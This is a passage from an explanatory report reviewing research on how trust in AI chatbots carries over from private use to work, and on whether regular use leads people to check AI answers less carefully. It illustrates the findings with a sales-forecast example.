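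Five points is small compared with a 60-point difference in performance, but people updated slowly, so their beliefs at the end of the two tasks probably differed by much less than 60 points. If they differed by 30 points, for example, about 18% of that difference would have carried over, which is less than the headline figure of 30% but still a real effect.

Biswas and colleagues also report that the AI's accuracy on the previous task no longer predicted a person's prior belief on the next task once they accounted for that person's posterior belief. This fits a simple sequence in which performance changes the belief and the belief then carries over.

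The random order doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task, because each level of accuracy was used for only one task. The assistant that got 30% right was always checking grammar. People may expect any AI to manage grammar, so failing at it could hurt trust more than failing equally often at travel planning. Varying the accuracy within each task would show whether this matters.

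### When is it reasonable to carry trust over?

Because the researchers expect rational users to reset their beliefs, they count any coefficient above zero as a bias. But some carry-over is justified when performance on one task is informative about the other, and a simple rule shows how much. Suppose that accuracy varies equally widely across AI systems on both tasks, and that the correlation between the two is *r*. The best guess for the new task is then:

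expected accuracy on the new task = average accuracy on the new task + *r* × (belief about the old task − average accuracy on the old task)

The participants' coefficient of 0.296 would be almost exactly right if the correlation were 0.3. If it were 0.8, as it might be for rewording emails and rewording reports, they would have carried over too little trust.

Carrying trust over misled people in this experiment. Each participant did one task at each accuracy level (30%, 60% and 90%), so the remaining two tasks averaged 45% after a first task at 90%, and 75% after a first task at 30%. Anyone who knew the design should have lowered their expectations after a good task. The participants didn't know it, so their mistake doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

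How much trust the kitchenware analyst should carry over depends on what the tasks have in common. A chatbot that adds up hotel bills correctly can probably add up order totals too. But good holiday plans are little evidence that it will notice that the hotel chain's order was a one-off, especially if the analyst has not given it the order list. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between chatbots' performance on typical private tasks and on typical professional ones, so it is hard to judge whether people generally carry over too much trust.

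### Losing trust in one part or in the whole system

Before chatbots, researchers asked a similar question about machines with several automated parts. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) distinguish component-specific trust, where a person loses trust only in the part that failed, from system-wide trust, where the failure also changes their trust in the other parts.

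Experiments have found that trust in one automated system only sometimes affects trust in another. In studies by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. When one subsystem was faulty, they lost trust only in that subsystem. Later studies, including one by Keller and Rice (2009), asked people to monitor aircraft gauges with the help of several automated aids. When one aid was unreliable, people also lost some trust in the aids that worked, though less than in the faulty one.

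Lopez and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload may encourage system-wide trust, because people have less freedom to decide how to use each part. They also point out that the three studies that ran over several days were among the few in which trust stayed specific to each part. If people learn to tell a system's parts apart with longer experience, hour-long experiments may overstate how widely trust spreads after a year of private use. However, the operators of the pasteurisation plant could see which part had failed, while private chatbot users often can't see that an answer is wrong.

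In one experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home to adjust the lights in four rooms. The automation worked perfectly at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time. Half the students heard one voice assistant for the whole house, and the other half heard a different voice for each room. In both groups, trust in the living-room automation roughly halved.

The other three rooms kept working perfectly. Students who heard one voice came to trust those rooms more, with average ratings rising from about 46 to 65 out of 100, while the trust of students who heard four voices barely changed. The failure seems to have made the other rooms look better by contrast. It may also have helped students notice that those rooms always worked, but students who heard four voices saw the same thing and did not react this way.

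A shared voice seems to link people's judgements of different functions, though it doesn't always spread distrust. The number of voices had no detectable effect on how often students used the automation. The link matters for chatbots because a general-purpose assistant does everything under one name and in one style, so people have little to help them judge its trip planning separately from its forecast reviews.

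Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found that distrust spread from one kind of question to another. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. The questions had fictional premises so participants could not look up the answers.

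In one version, the AI gave confident wrong answers to either trivia or maths questions, but not both. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type of question with these errors and by 0.53 cents on the other type, so more than half of the drop carried over.

This figure probably overstates the carry-over to expect from home to work. The two kinds of question alternated within a few minutes, and both came with the same confidence score. People bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, so a smaller bet may mean they no longer believed the score, rather than that they thought the AI was bad at maths. It would be reasonable to distrust a misleading score wherever it appears.

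Distrust can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Richardson, Sachan and Schecter in which a badly performing algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. An employee who has had bad experiences with a chatbot at home might therefore avoid a company assistant that runs on a different and better model. This underreliance is easy to overlook because people don't see the useful answers they would have received.

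### How similar the tasks seem

Experiments with robots suggest that trust carries over mainly between similar tasks. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019), 32 people watched a household robot succeed or fail at two tasks, such as picking up different objects. They rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot with those tasks and with others they had not seen it do.

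After people watched a robot do one task, their trust in it on an unseen task of the same category was on average 0.28 points away from their trust in it on the task they had watched. For a task of a different category, such as finding its way around a room instead of picking things up, the gap was 1.78 points. Watching the robot also changed people's trust in the other category, but by less. The researchers found a similar pattern with a simulated self-driving car.

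How far trust carried over also depended on the difficulty of the tasks. People who saw the car succeed at a difficult manoeuvre tended to trust it with easier ones, and the gap between their trust in the two tasks was 1.25 points. Those who saw it succeed at an easy manoeuvre were slower to trust it with difficult ones, and their gap was 2.43 points. If trust in chatbots works the same way, a year of good packing lists should do little to make the analyst trust a chatbot's forecast reviews, as long as the analyst sees reviewing a forecast as a different and harder task.

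The month-long ChatGPT trial by Shi and colleagues also suggests that trust carries over little from one task to another, since non-personal conversations barely changed people's willingness to turn to AI for personal issues.

By contrast, *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) found little evidence that trust carried over. In virtual reality, one group worked with a robot that repaired tubes on a spaceship and then met the same robot in a warehouse. Another group met it only in the warehouse. The groups, 51 people in all, gave the robot similar average ratings for trust and capability on ten warehouse tasks. In a second study, 29 more people saw the robot make several mistakes on the spaceship, and their average ratings barely differed from those of the other groups.

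These results are weak evidence that trust does not carry over. With only 25 to 29 people in each group, the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect. The faulty robot also made its mistakes during a tutorial and then worked properly, so participants had some reason to overlook them.

One difference did appear in how much people trusted the robot to fix broken equipment in the warehouse. The median rating was 3.5 out of 5 among people who had worked with it on the spaceship and 2 among those who had not. Even those who had seen the faulty robot gave a median of 3. Everyone who had worked with the robot had learned that it had a built-in welder, which was not visible in the warehouse. They applied a specific fact about its abilities to the new task, and this is often the most useful thing to carry over. Someone who discovers at home that a chatbot can read a photographed receipt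 has good reason to try it on an invoice.

In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing some warehouse tasks and rated how much they trusted it with other tasks. Overall, task similarity did not predict trust. The correlation was positive for 12 people, negative for 23 and absent for 17, and Law and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends entirely on the individual. But each person rated only four pairs of tasks, and a correlation based on four points can easily be positive or negative by chance. The study therefore can't establish that people differ in how they generalise trust, although they may well do so.

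Chatbot users trust AI more for some tasks than for others. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 University of Edinburgh students, who trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and least for entertainment and citing sources. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent and trusted it more to make recommendations (3.95 on average) than to draft emails (3.10). They also wanted much more say over the emails before the agent acted. The study attributes this to discomfort with actions that people can't undo, so trust seems to depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as its likelihood.

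Trust can differ between tasks and still carry over from one to another. Everyone may trust a chatbot less with references than with code, while people who have had good experiences trust it more with both. The Edinburgh survey shows signs of this pattern. Students gave ChatGPT low marks for references, but their trust in its references was more closely related to their overall trust in it than their ratings for any other task were.

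Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than other students did (3.43 compared with 2.85 out of 5). Good experiences may build general trust, or people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more often.

### Judging an AI by what people find difficult

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people use their ideas about human ability to judge what an AI's success or failure on one task reveals about other tasks. If a colleague solves a difficult equation, we can reasonably assume they can also add up a column of figures. People expect the same of an AI, although what is easy for a person may not be easy for a machine.

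Their model assumes people think an AI's success depends on its general ability and on how hard the task is for humans. As an invented example, suppose a person thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. They expect a strong AI to succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a weak AI to succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones.

| What the person sees | Their belief that the AI is strong |
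|---|---|
| Success on an easy task | 58% |
| Failure on an easy task | 14% |
| Success on a hard task | 83% |
| Failure on a hard task | 36% |

Some people decide that an AI is strong after it succeeds at one hard task, or weak after it fails at one easy task, and then apply that conclusion to every other task.

To test the idea, the researchers used 414 maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and people solved 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the rest. Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems people found harder, though their estimates for it fell about half as steeply as their estimates for a randomly chosen person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

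This reasoning can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, 117 participants chose between a human and an AI for two sets of maths problems. The human was better on the easy set (78% right compared with 66%), and the AI was far better on the hard set (66% compared with 23%), so the best strategy was to use the human for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Participants made 60 practice choices with feedback before they decided.

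When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". A chatty, humanlike design may therefore make it harder for people to learn where an AI is weak, even after a lot of practice.

ChatGPT 3.5 is out of date, so its scores don't show which tasks current models do badly. The results about how people draw conclusions are more likely to still hold. They suggest a danger for the kitchenware analyst, who may have watched the chatbot write a spreadsheet formula that few colleagues could manage. Anyone who reads the order list can easily notice a one-off order, so the analyst may assume the chatbot has noticed it too and skip that check.

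In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux found the opposite risk. They showed parents and expectant parents useless answers from real conversations. Some answers at least addressed a related topic, while others were misunderstandings that no reasonable person would make. Other parents had rated both kinds equally useless.

Participants who saw the chatbot make stranger mistakes lost more trust in it, even though it answered most questions well. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. One bizarre reply at home could similarly put someone off using AI for work it does reliably.

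People do not generalise to every task, however. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that people use an AI's ability in maths to judge its ability in physics, but not its knowledge of literature. This fits the robot experiments, in which trust carried over mainly between tasks that seemed alike. Whether people see two tasks as similar may therefore matter more than whether one is done at home and the other at work.

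### The employer's name on the chatbot

When employees move from a private chatbot to their employer's, the system's name and appearance change along with the task. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed students and staff at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot. By default, it ran on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The university had added its logo and colours and changed some settings, but had not retrained the model.

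Among the 526 respondents, 116 regularly used both chatbots. They used the university's almost entirely for study or work, and ChatGPT for a mixture of private and work purposes. The survey asked them to rate both for study or work only:

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| False or invented statements noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
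| Caution about false statements | 4.18 | 4.13 |

People trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT and thought it made fewer things up. These differences remained among the 68 people who had never switched it to another model. The researchers' tests gave no good reason to think it was more accurate. It gave false answers to 25 of 50 trick questions based on common misconceptions, compared with 19 for ChatGPT. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that it was worse either. On a larger test of recognising false statements, the two performed almost equally well.

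The institution's label may therefore have raised trust, but the survey can't isolate its effect. The university did not use the chats to train models and processed the data within the EU, which gave people good reason to worry less about privacy and perhaps to trust the system more. Its chatbot also lacked the warning about mistakes that ChatGPT displays below the text box. People who used only the university's chatbot didn't trust it significantly more than people who used only ChatGPT trusted theirs, so the difference may appear mainly when people can compare the two. Randomly assigning people to the same chatbot with or without the employer's logo would test the label's effect.

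People who trusted ChatGPT more also tended to trust the university's chatbot more, despite the different labels. The published averages and the variation around them imply a correlation of roughly 0.55 between the two. Some of this could be trust carrying over from one chatbot to the other, but a general readiness to trust would produce the same pattern. People who trusted the university more also tended to trust both chatbots more, which hints at such a readiness.

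An employer that puts its name on a familiar model may therefore add to any trust its staff bring from home, even though the answers are no more reliable. In this survey, the additional trust did not come with less self-reported caution. However, the questions about caution formed an unreliable scale, and people may not check answers the way they say they do.

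## Does regular use make people check AI less at work?

People probably check AI less as they get used to it, but the evidence is indirect. Experiments show that trained professionals accept some wrong AI answers, and workers report less critical thinking when they are confident in the AI. No study appears to have tracked how much workers check AI over months of regular use, or compared how the same people check a chatbot at home and at work.

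### How checking declines

The worry that regular use makes people check less is older than chatbots. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems and connected two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it appears when people have to divide their attention between tasks. Automation bias can make people miss problems that the machine has not flagged. They explained both largely by where people direct their attention, and found both in experts as well as novices.

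The kitchenware analyst might go through the same process. At first, the analyst compares each of the chatbot's forecast reviews with the order list. Most of the reviews are right, so the analyst reasonably expects the next check to find nothing. Other work is waiting, so the analyst starts to skim the order list and later stops opening it. The analyst then notices fewer errors, partly because they have stopped looking, and the chatbot seems more reliable than ever. When the chatbot misses the hotel chain's one-off order, the analyst doesn't catch the mistake.

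Private use could start this process before people use AI at work. Someone who asks a chatbot for gift ideas or a summary of a film rarely finds out that an answer was wrong, and unchecked answers can feel like correct ones. Even a run of answers confirmed to be correct is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. If errors are independent, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time will get ten answers in a row right about 35% of the time.

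An invented example shows what a check is worth. Suppose the analyst's company has a chatbot review 1,000 forecasts a year. Checking one review takes $20 of the analyst's time and catches 95% of the chatbot's errors. An error that gets through costs $1,000 on average. The expected saving from one check is then:

error rate × share of errors that a check catches × cost of an error

If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a check saves $95 on average (0.10 × 0.95 × $1,000), nearly five times what it costs. At 99% accuracy, a check saves only $9.50, less than half its cost. Above about 98% accuracy, checking everything costs more than it saves.

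The number of errors that get through depends on how much the analyst still checks:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Reviews the analyst checks | Errors the chatbot makes | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 99% | All 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 500 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 9.1 |

Between the first row and the last, the chatbot's errors and the analyst's checks both fall to a tenth of their earlier level, yet the number of errors that get through nearly doubles. This happens only because the original checks were so thorough. If they had caught 80% of errors instead of 95%, 20 would have got through at the start, twice as many as the better chatbot makes in total.

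Checking less can also be the right decision. With the 99% chatbot, the company would lose about $10,000 a year if the analyst checked nothing, but checking everything would cost $20,000 in working time and still miss $500 of errors. But an analyst who gets used to the average case may treat an unusual one the same way. If the pan order could lose the company $50,000, checking that forecast is worth $475 even at 99% accuracy.

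Misjudging the AI's accuracy is also dangerous, and this is where a belief carried over from private use could do the most damage. If an analyst expects 99% accuracy because the chatbot did so well at home, but it gets only 90% of forecasts right, the analyst will think a check is worth $9.50 when it is worth $95.

Better AI also makes it harder for an employer to keep people checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an economic model of this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They argue that as errors become rarer, companies have to pay reviewers more to stay vigilant, and may rationally accept occasional failures or even prefer a less reliable AI.

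A simplified version shows why. Suppose the company can't see whether the analyst checks a forecast, so it pays a bonus whenever no error gets through. If the AI is 90% accurate, checking raises the analyst's chance of the bonus by 9.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $211 per forecast to justify $20 of effort. At 99% accuracy, checking raises the chance by less than one point, and the bonus must be about $2,105, which the analyst would collect nearly every time even without checking.

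Real employers have cheaper methods than this, such as spot checks, and many people check their work out of professional pride. Bastani and Cachon's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how much checking falls in any workplace. They also point out that predictable weaknesses help. A reviewer who knows that a chatbot is bad at spotting one-off orders can check for those and skip the rest.

### Professionals who receive wrong answers

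Training does not seem to protect professionals fully from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional sources or both. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

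The physicians with the altered recommendations scored 73.3% on the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the harm in each altered case was about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the preferred diagnosis. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

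This trial is good evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show that regular use makes the bias worse. The physicians worked through six cases in one sitting, so they had no long run of correct answers to make them complacent. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but this matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors. A newer model's own errors would be rarer and might be harder to spot.

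*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 office workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them, often by testing the output against the requirements of the task or comparing it with outside sources.

Respondents rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that AI could do each task. Each additional point of confidence was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69). For example, someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on one task would have about a 43% chance on a similar task where their confidence in the AI was one point higher.

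After the researchers accounted for confidence on the specific task, people's general trust in generative AI did not predict whether they thought critically. So if good experiences with AI at home make an analyst check less at work, they probably do so by making the analyst more confident about the work task itself, since greater general trust in AI may not be enough.

When respondents explained why they had not thought critically, 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on AI, and some said it had already done similar tasks well. One respondent had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and was so sure of the result that they never thought to check it.

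The survey can't show whether these people were wrong to skip the check. Someone may be confident in the AI because it does the task well, and Lee and colleagues did not record whether the answers were correct. They also relied on people's memories of their own thinking, which may be least accurate for tasks done with little thought. They surveyed people only once, so the results don't show that anyone's checking had declined.

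### What chat logs can and can't show

Logs don't rely on people's memory, but they record only the checking that people do in the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a Claude model to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

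People gave Claude more direction in these conversations but evaluated its work less:

| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

One explanation is that a document that looks finished seems to need no further questions. If so, the analyst should be more careful with a neatly formatted forecast than with a rough answer in the chat. But people may also check artifacts outside the chat, where the logs don't record it. A programmer runs the code, and an analyst might compare the new spreadsheet with the order list or ask a colleague to read it. Anthropic mentions this possibility too, and adds that facts may matter less for many artifacts, such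 as a page layout.

The analysis also covers only conversations with several turns, so it leaves out the ones that should worry an employer most, such as when an analyst asks "Does this look right?", reads one reply and leaves. Even within this sample, users who refined their work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who didn't.

The researchers did not separate private from professional conversations, so the only evidence of a difference between them is indirect and comes from the days of the week. Users refined their work in 81.4% of Saturday conversations, compared with 87.9% on the highest weekday. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a modest difference between casual and purposeful use. The evidence is weak because people also work on Saturdays and chat privately during the week, and comparing Saturday with the highest weekday, rather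 than the weekday average, exaggerates the gap. Users can also refine a text without checking it.

### The skill and patience to check

To catch an AI's error, people often need the ability to do at least part of the task themselves and the willingness to make the effort. Recent experiments suggest that using AI can reduce both, at least for a short time.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and let a random half use GPT-5 for most of them. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the group that never had it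 solved 73% and skipped 11%.

That first result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but those with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group but only 75% of the other group remained in the analysis, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

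A second experiment fixed this problem by testing everyone before the AI became available. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This experiment supports a small drop in unaided performance but doesn't clearly support a drop in persistence. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, pointed to drops in both.

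How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But asking for answers may not have caused the lower score. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, far more than the group without access, even though neither group had any help. The groups must have differed in ways that the short initial test did not reveal, such as how much they cared about doing well.

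The participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had no stake in the results. The experiment measured what happened minutes after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, so it does not show whether the effect lasts until the next working day or grows over years.

A longer study found a similar pattern in a task closer to checking. In MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items without help.

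The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items afterwards fell over the month, and by the fourth week was lower than at the start. They remained about as good at recognising real news but became worse at spotting fakes. Someone reviewing AI output at work who changed in the same way would still approve correct forecasts but miss more of the wrong ones.

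All 67 people used the chatbot, so the study can't separate its effect from boredom or from changes in how people approached the task. The researchers also found that people did worse afterwards when the chatbot gave the answer straight away or mainly listed facts, and better when it asked questions and led them through the reasoning. This is also a correlation, since someone who struggles or loses interest may prompt the chatbot to answer more directly, for instance by replying with a single word.

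Neither study had people look for mistakes in an AI's answers, so any effect on checking at work is an inference. Such an effect is most plausible for skills people practise both at home and at work. An analyst who lets a chatbot do all the household budget arithmetic may become slower at noticing an implausible total in a forecast, but having the chatbot plan every holiday should do little harm to that skill.

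### Do stakes and accountability make people careful?

People often have more reason to check AI answers at work than at home. A mistake at work may cost money or embarrass them in front of a manager, and they usually know more about their job than about what they ask a chatbot in private. If these reasons are strong enough, people may not carry careless habits from home into their work.

The survey by Lee and colleagues partly supports this view. Respondents most often said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes (116 of 319). One used ChatGPT to write professional development records for pharmacists and double-checked them for fear of suspension. Another 55 said they had skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial. Expertise also seemed to help. The odds of critical thinking were about 30% higher for each additional point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task,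 and about 36% higher for each additional point of confidence in evaluating the AI's answer.

Software developers give a similar account. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 practitioners, many of whom used language models daily. Some turned to a model before the documentation or a colleague, but participants also said they verified its output. These self-reports suggest that people can use AI regularly and still check it. Programmers may find checking unusually easy, because code that doesn't run produces an error at once, while a bad sales forecast can go unnoticed for months.

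But work also gives people reasons not to check. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 respondents said they lacked the time. A sales representative with a daily quota said they used AI to save time and had little room to think about the result. Eleven people said that checking was not their job, including a marketing writer whose colleagues verified the text later. This is safe only if those colleagues do check, and the purchasing manager who orders the pans may assume that the analyst already has.

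People may also overestimate how much high stakes change their behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In one, higher risk lowered people's stated trust in AI advice more than their actual reliance on it. In another, people who saw the AI make errors reported less trust but still relied on it too much. Six studies is a small number, and in several the risk was only part of a story that participants read. Still, an analyst who claims to be more careful with important forecasts may be only slightly more careful.

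Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer either correctly or incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, access to it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong.

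In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. This reduced cognitive surrender, as these participants did better and overruled the faulty chatbot more often, but its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. Real work often provides weaker incentives and slower feedback, since an analyst's pay rarely depends on a single forecast and the outcome is known only months later. But an analyst knows the company's orders better than participants knew the puzzles.

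Workers are also held accountable when other people can see how much they use AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied less on AI because they expected the manager evaluating them to give lower scores to people who relied on it heavily. The expectation was realistic, at least judging by their peers. When workers took the manager's role, they gave others lower scores for relying on AI, even after taking accuracy into account.

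People can rely less on AI without checking it any better. A person who worries about looking lazy may reject correct answers, or move their AI use to a personal account where nobody can see it. If the analyst is held accountable for having used a chatbot, they have a reason to hide it. Accountability for the quality of the forecast instead gives them a reason to open the order list.

What a company calls its AI may also affect who feels responsible. Two articles about an experiment by researchers at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG make claims much broader than the original result. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* says managers start to review an AI's work less carefully as soon as they think of it as a coworker. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an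 employee.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a March 2026 draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which finance and human resources managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. Everyone reviewed the same documents, but a random third of managers read that the drafter was an AI tool, another third that it was an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, and the rest that it was a human employee named Alex. Across the 813 managers in the analysis, these descriptions made no detectable difference to how well they found the errors.

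Managers reviewed documents less accurately when they thought the work came from an AI employee rather than an AI tool, but only if their companies already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts. Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. At these companies, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work averaged 0.44, and those who thought it was an AI employee's work scored about 0.07 (16%) lower. Managers in the AI employee group also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and the AI about 8 points more.

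This fits the idea that people check less when they feel less responsible, but it needs confirmation in a larger sample. In the initial survey, 23% of managers worked at companies with AI agents on their charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, only about 60 managers in this group read each description. The researchers did not find the same pattern among managers who used AI more, or who worked in large firms or the technology industry. Heavy use of AI therefore does not seem to explain why these managers checked less.

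These managers were also 22 percentage points more likely, from a baseline of 50%, to ask for a further review when the draft supposedly came from an AI employee. Some of these requests may have been sensible, because the researchers rewarded managers who asked for help after catching fewer than half of the errors and penalised those who asked without needing it. In a real company, a second review would protect against the first manager's mistakes only if the next person read the document closely instead of assuming the manager already had.

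## Do ways of prompting carry over?

How easily people can check an answer depends partly on what they asked for. An analyst who asks a chatbot which orders look unusual, rather than whether any do, gets a list to compare with the company's records. Experienced chatbot users prompt differently from newer ones, and their conversations succeed slightly more often. It is unclear how much of this comes from practice, and there is even less evidence on whether private practice affects prompts at work.

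### Four casual habits and one forecast

Casual users benefit from asking short questions, giving little background, taking the first answer, and hinting at the answer they hope for. Someone choosing a film can type five words, reject a bad suggestion at a glance, and lose only a few seconds. They don't need to explain their taste, because they will judge the suggestion themselves.

Private chats also produce different things from work chats. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal conversations with Claude most often produce explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), while 6% produce a document. At work, documents and reports are the most common product, at 20%. Private use therefore gives people little practice in asking for something that others will act on.

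To see how the casual style can fail, suppose the kitchenware wholesaler sold 13,000 pans last spring, including the 4,000 that the hotel chain bought for its new kitchens. The analyst adds 5% for growth and forecasts 13,650 pans for this spring. Without the hotel order, the forecast would be 9,450. In the style of a private chat, the analyst might paste in the forecast and write:

> Does this look right? I think 13,650 pans for spring is pretty solid.

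A fuller request would be:

> Our purchasing manager will order stock based on this forecast. I took last spring's sales of 13,000 pans and added 5% for growth. The attached list shows every order from last spring by customer. Which of those orders might not repeat this year? Recalculate the forecast without them, and tell me which assumptions you couldn't check.

The short question is ambiguous because "look right" could refer to the layout, the arithmetic or the assumptions. The arithmetic is correct, so a chatbot that checks only that can accurately say the forecast looks right. The missing order list is a bigger problem, because without it even an excellent model can't identify that one customer bought nearly a third of last spring's pans. "Pretty solid" also shows which answer the analyst would like, so a favourable reply is weaker evidence that the forecast is sound.

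Even with the fuller prompt, the first answer can still be wrong. Suppose the chatbot leaves out both the hotel order and a department store's order for 1,500 pans, which the store repeats every spring. The new forecast is 7,875 pans, or 1,575 too few. The analyst could catch this by asking why the chatbot left out the store, or by adding the order lists from earlier years. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that users who refine their work over several messages question Claude's reasoning more often.

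A short opening question is not harmful in itself. An analyst who starts with "Does this look right?", then attaches the order list and asks about large customers, may reach the same result in four messages. Researchers therefore need whole conversations, not just opening lines, to judge someone's prompting style.

### Where the casual style comes from

Some of these habits are probably older than chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* argues that people learned from search engines to leave out context, although including it gets better answers from chatbots. This is a plausible explanation for why people write short prompts, but the study did not compare people's searches with their chats.

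Prompting habits may also come from talking to other people. In 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people without expertise in AI wrote prompts as if they were instructing a person. Brief instructions often work between colleagues because both know the background. A colleague who remembers the hotel order could usefully answer "Does this look right?"

Better models have made careful wording less important. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed office workers in the winter of 2024–25. One, who wrote bids for a marketing agency, had learned not to put several instructions into one sentence because the AI might follow only the first. Such tricks should matter much less with models that, like Claude, can now work on their own for hours.

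Some products also need fewer messages from the user. For conversations that produced a blog post or article, Anthropic reports a median of 13 rounds in Claude's chat app and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The median was a single prompt in the coding agent Claude Code, although the requests were similar. People who use Claude Code may differ from those who use the chat app, but the contrast suggests that prompting style depends on the product as well as the person. It also fits the idea that a new app weakens old habits by removing their cues.

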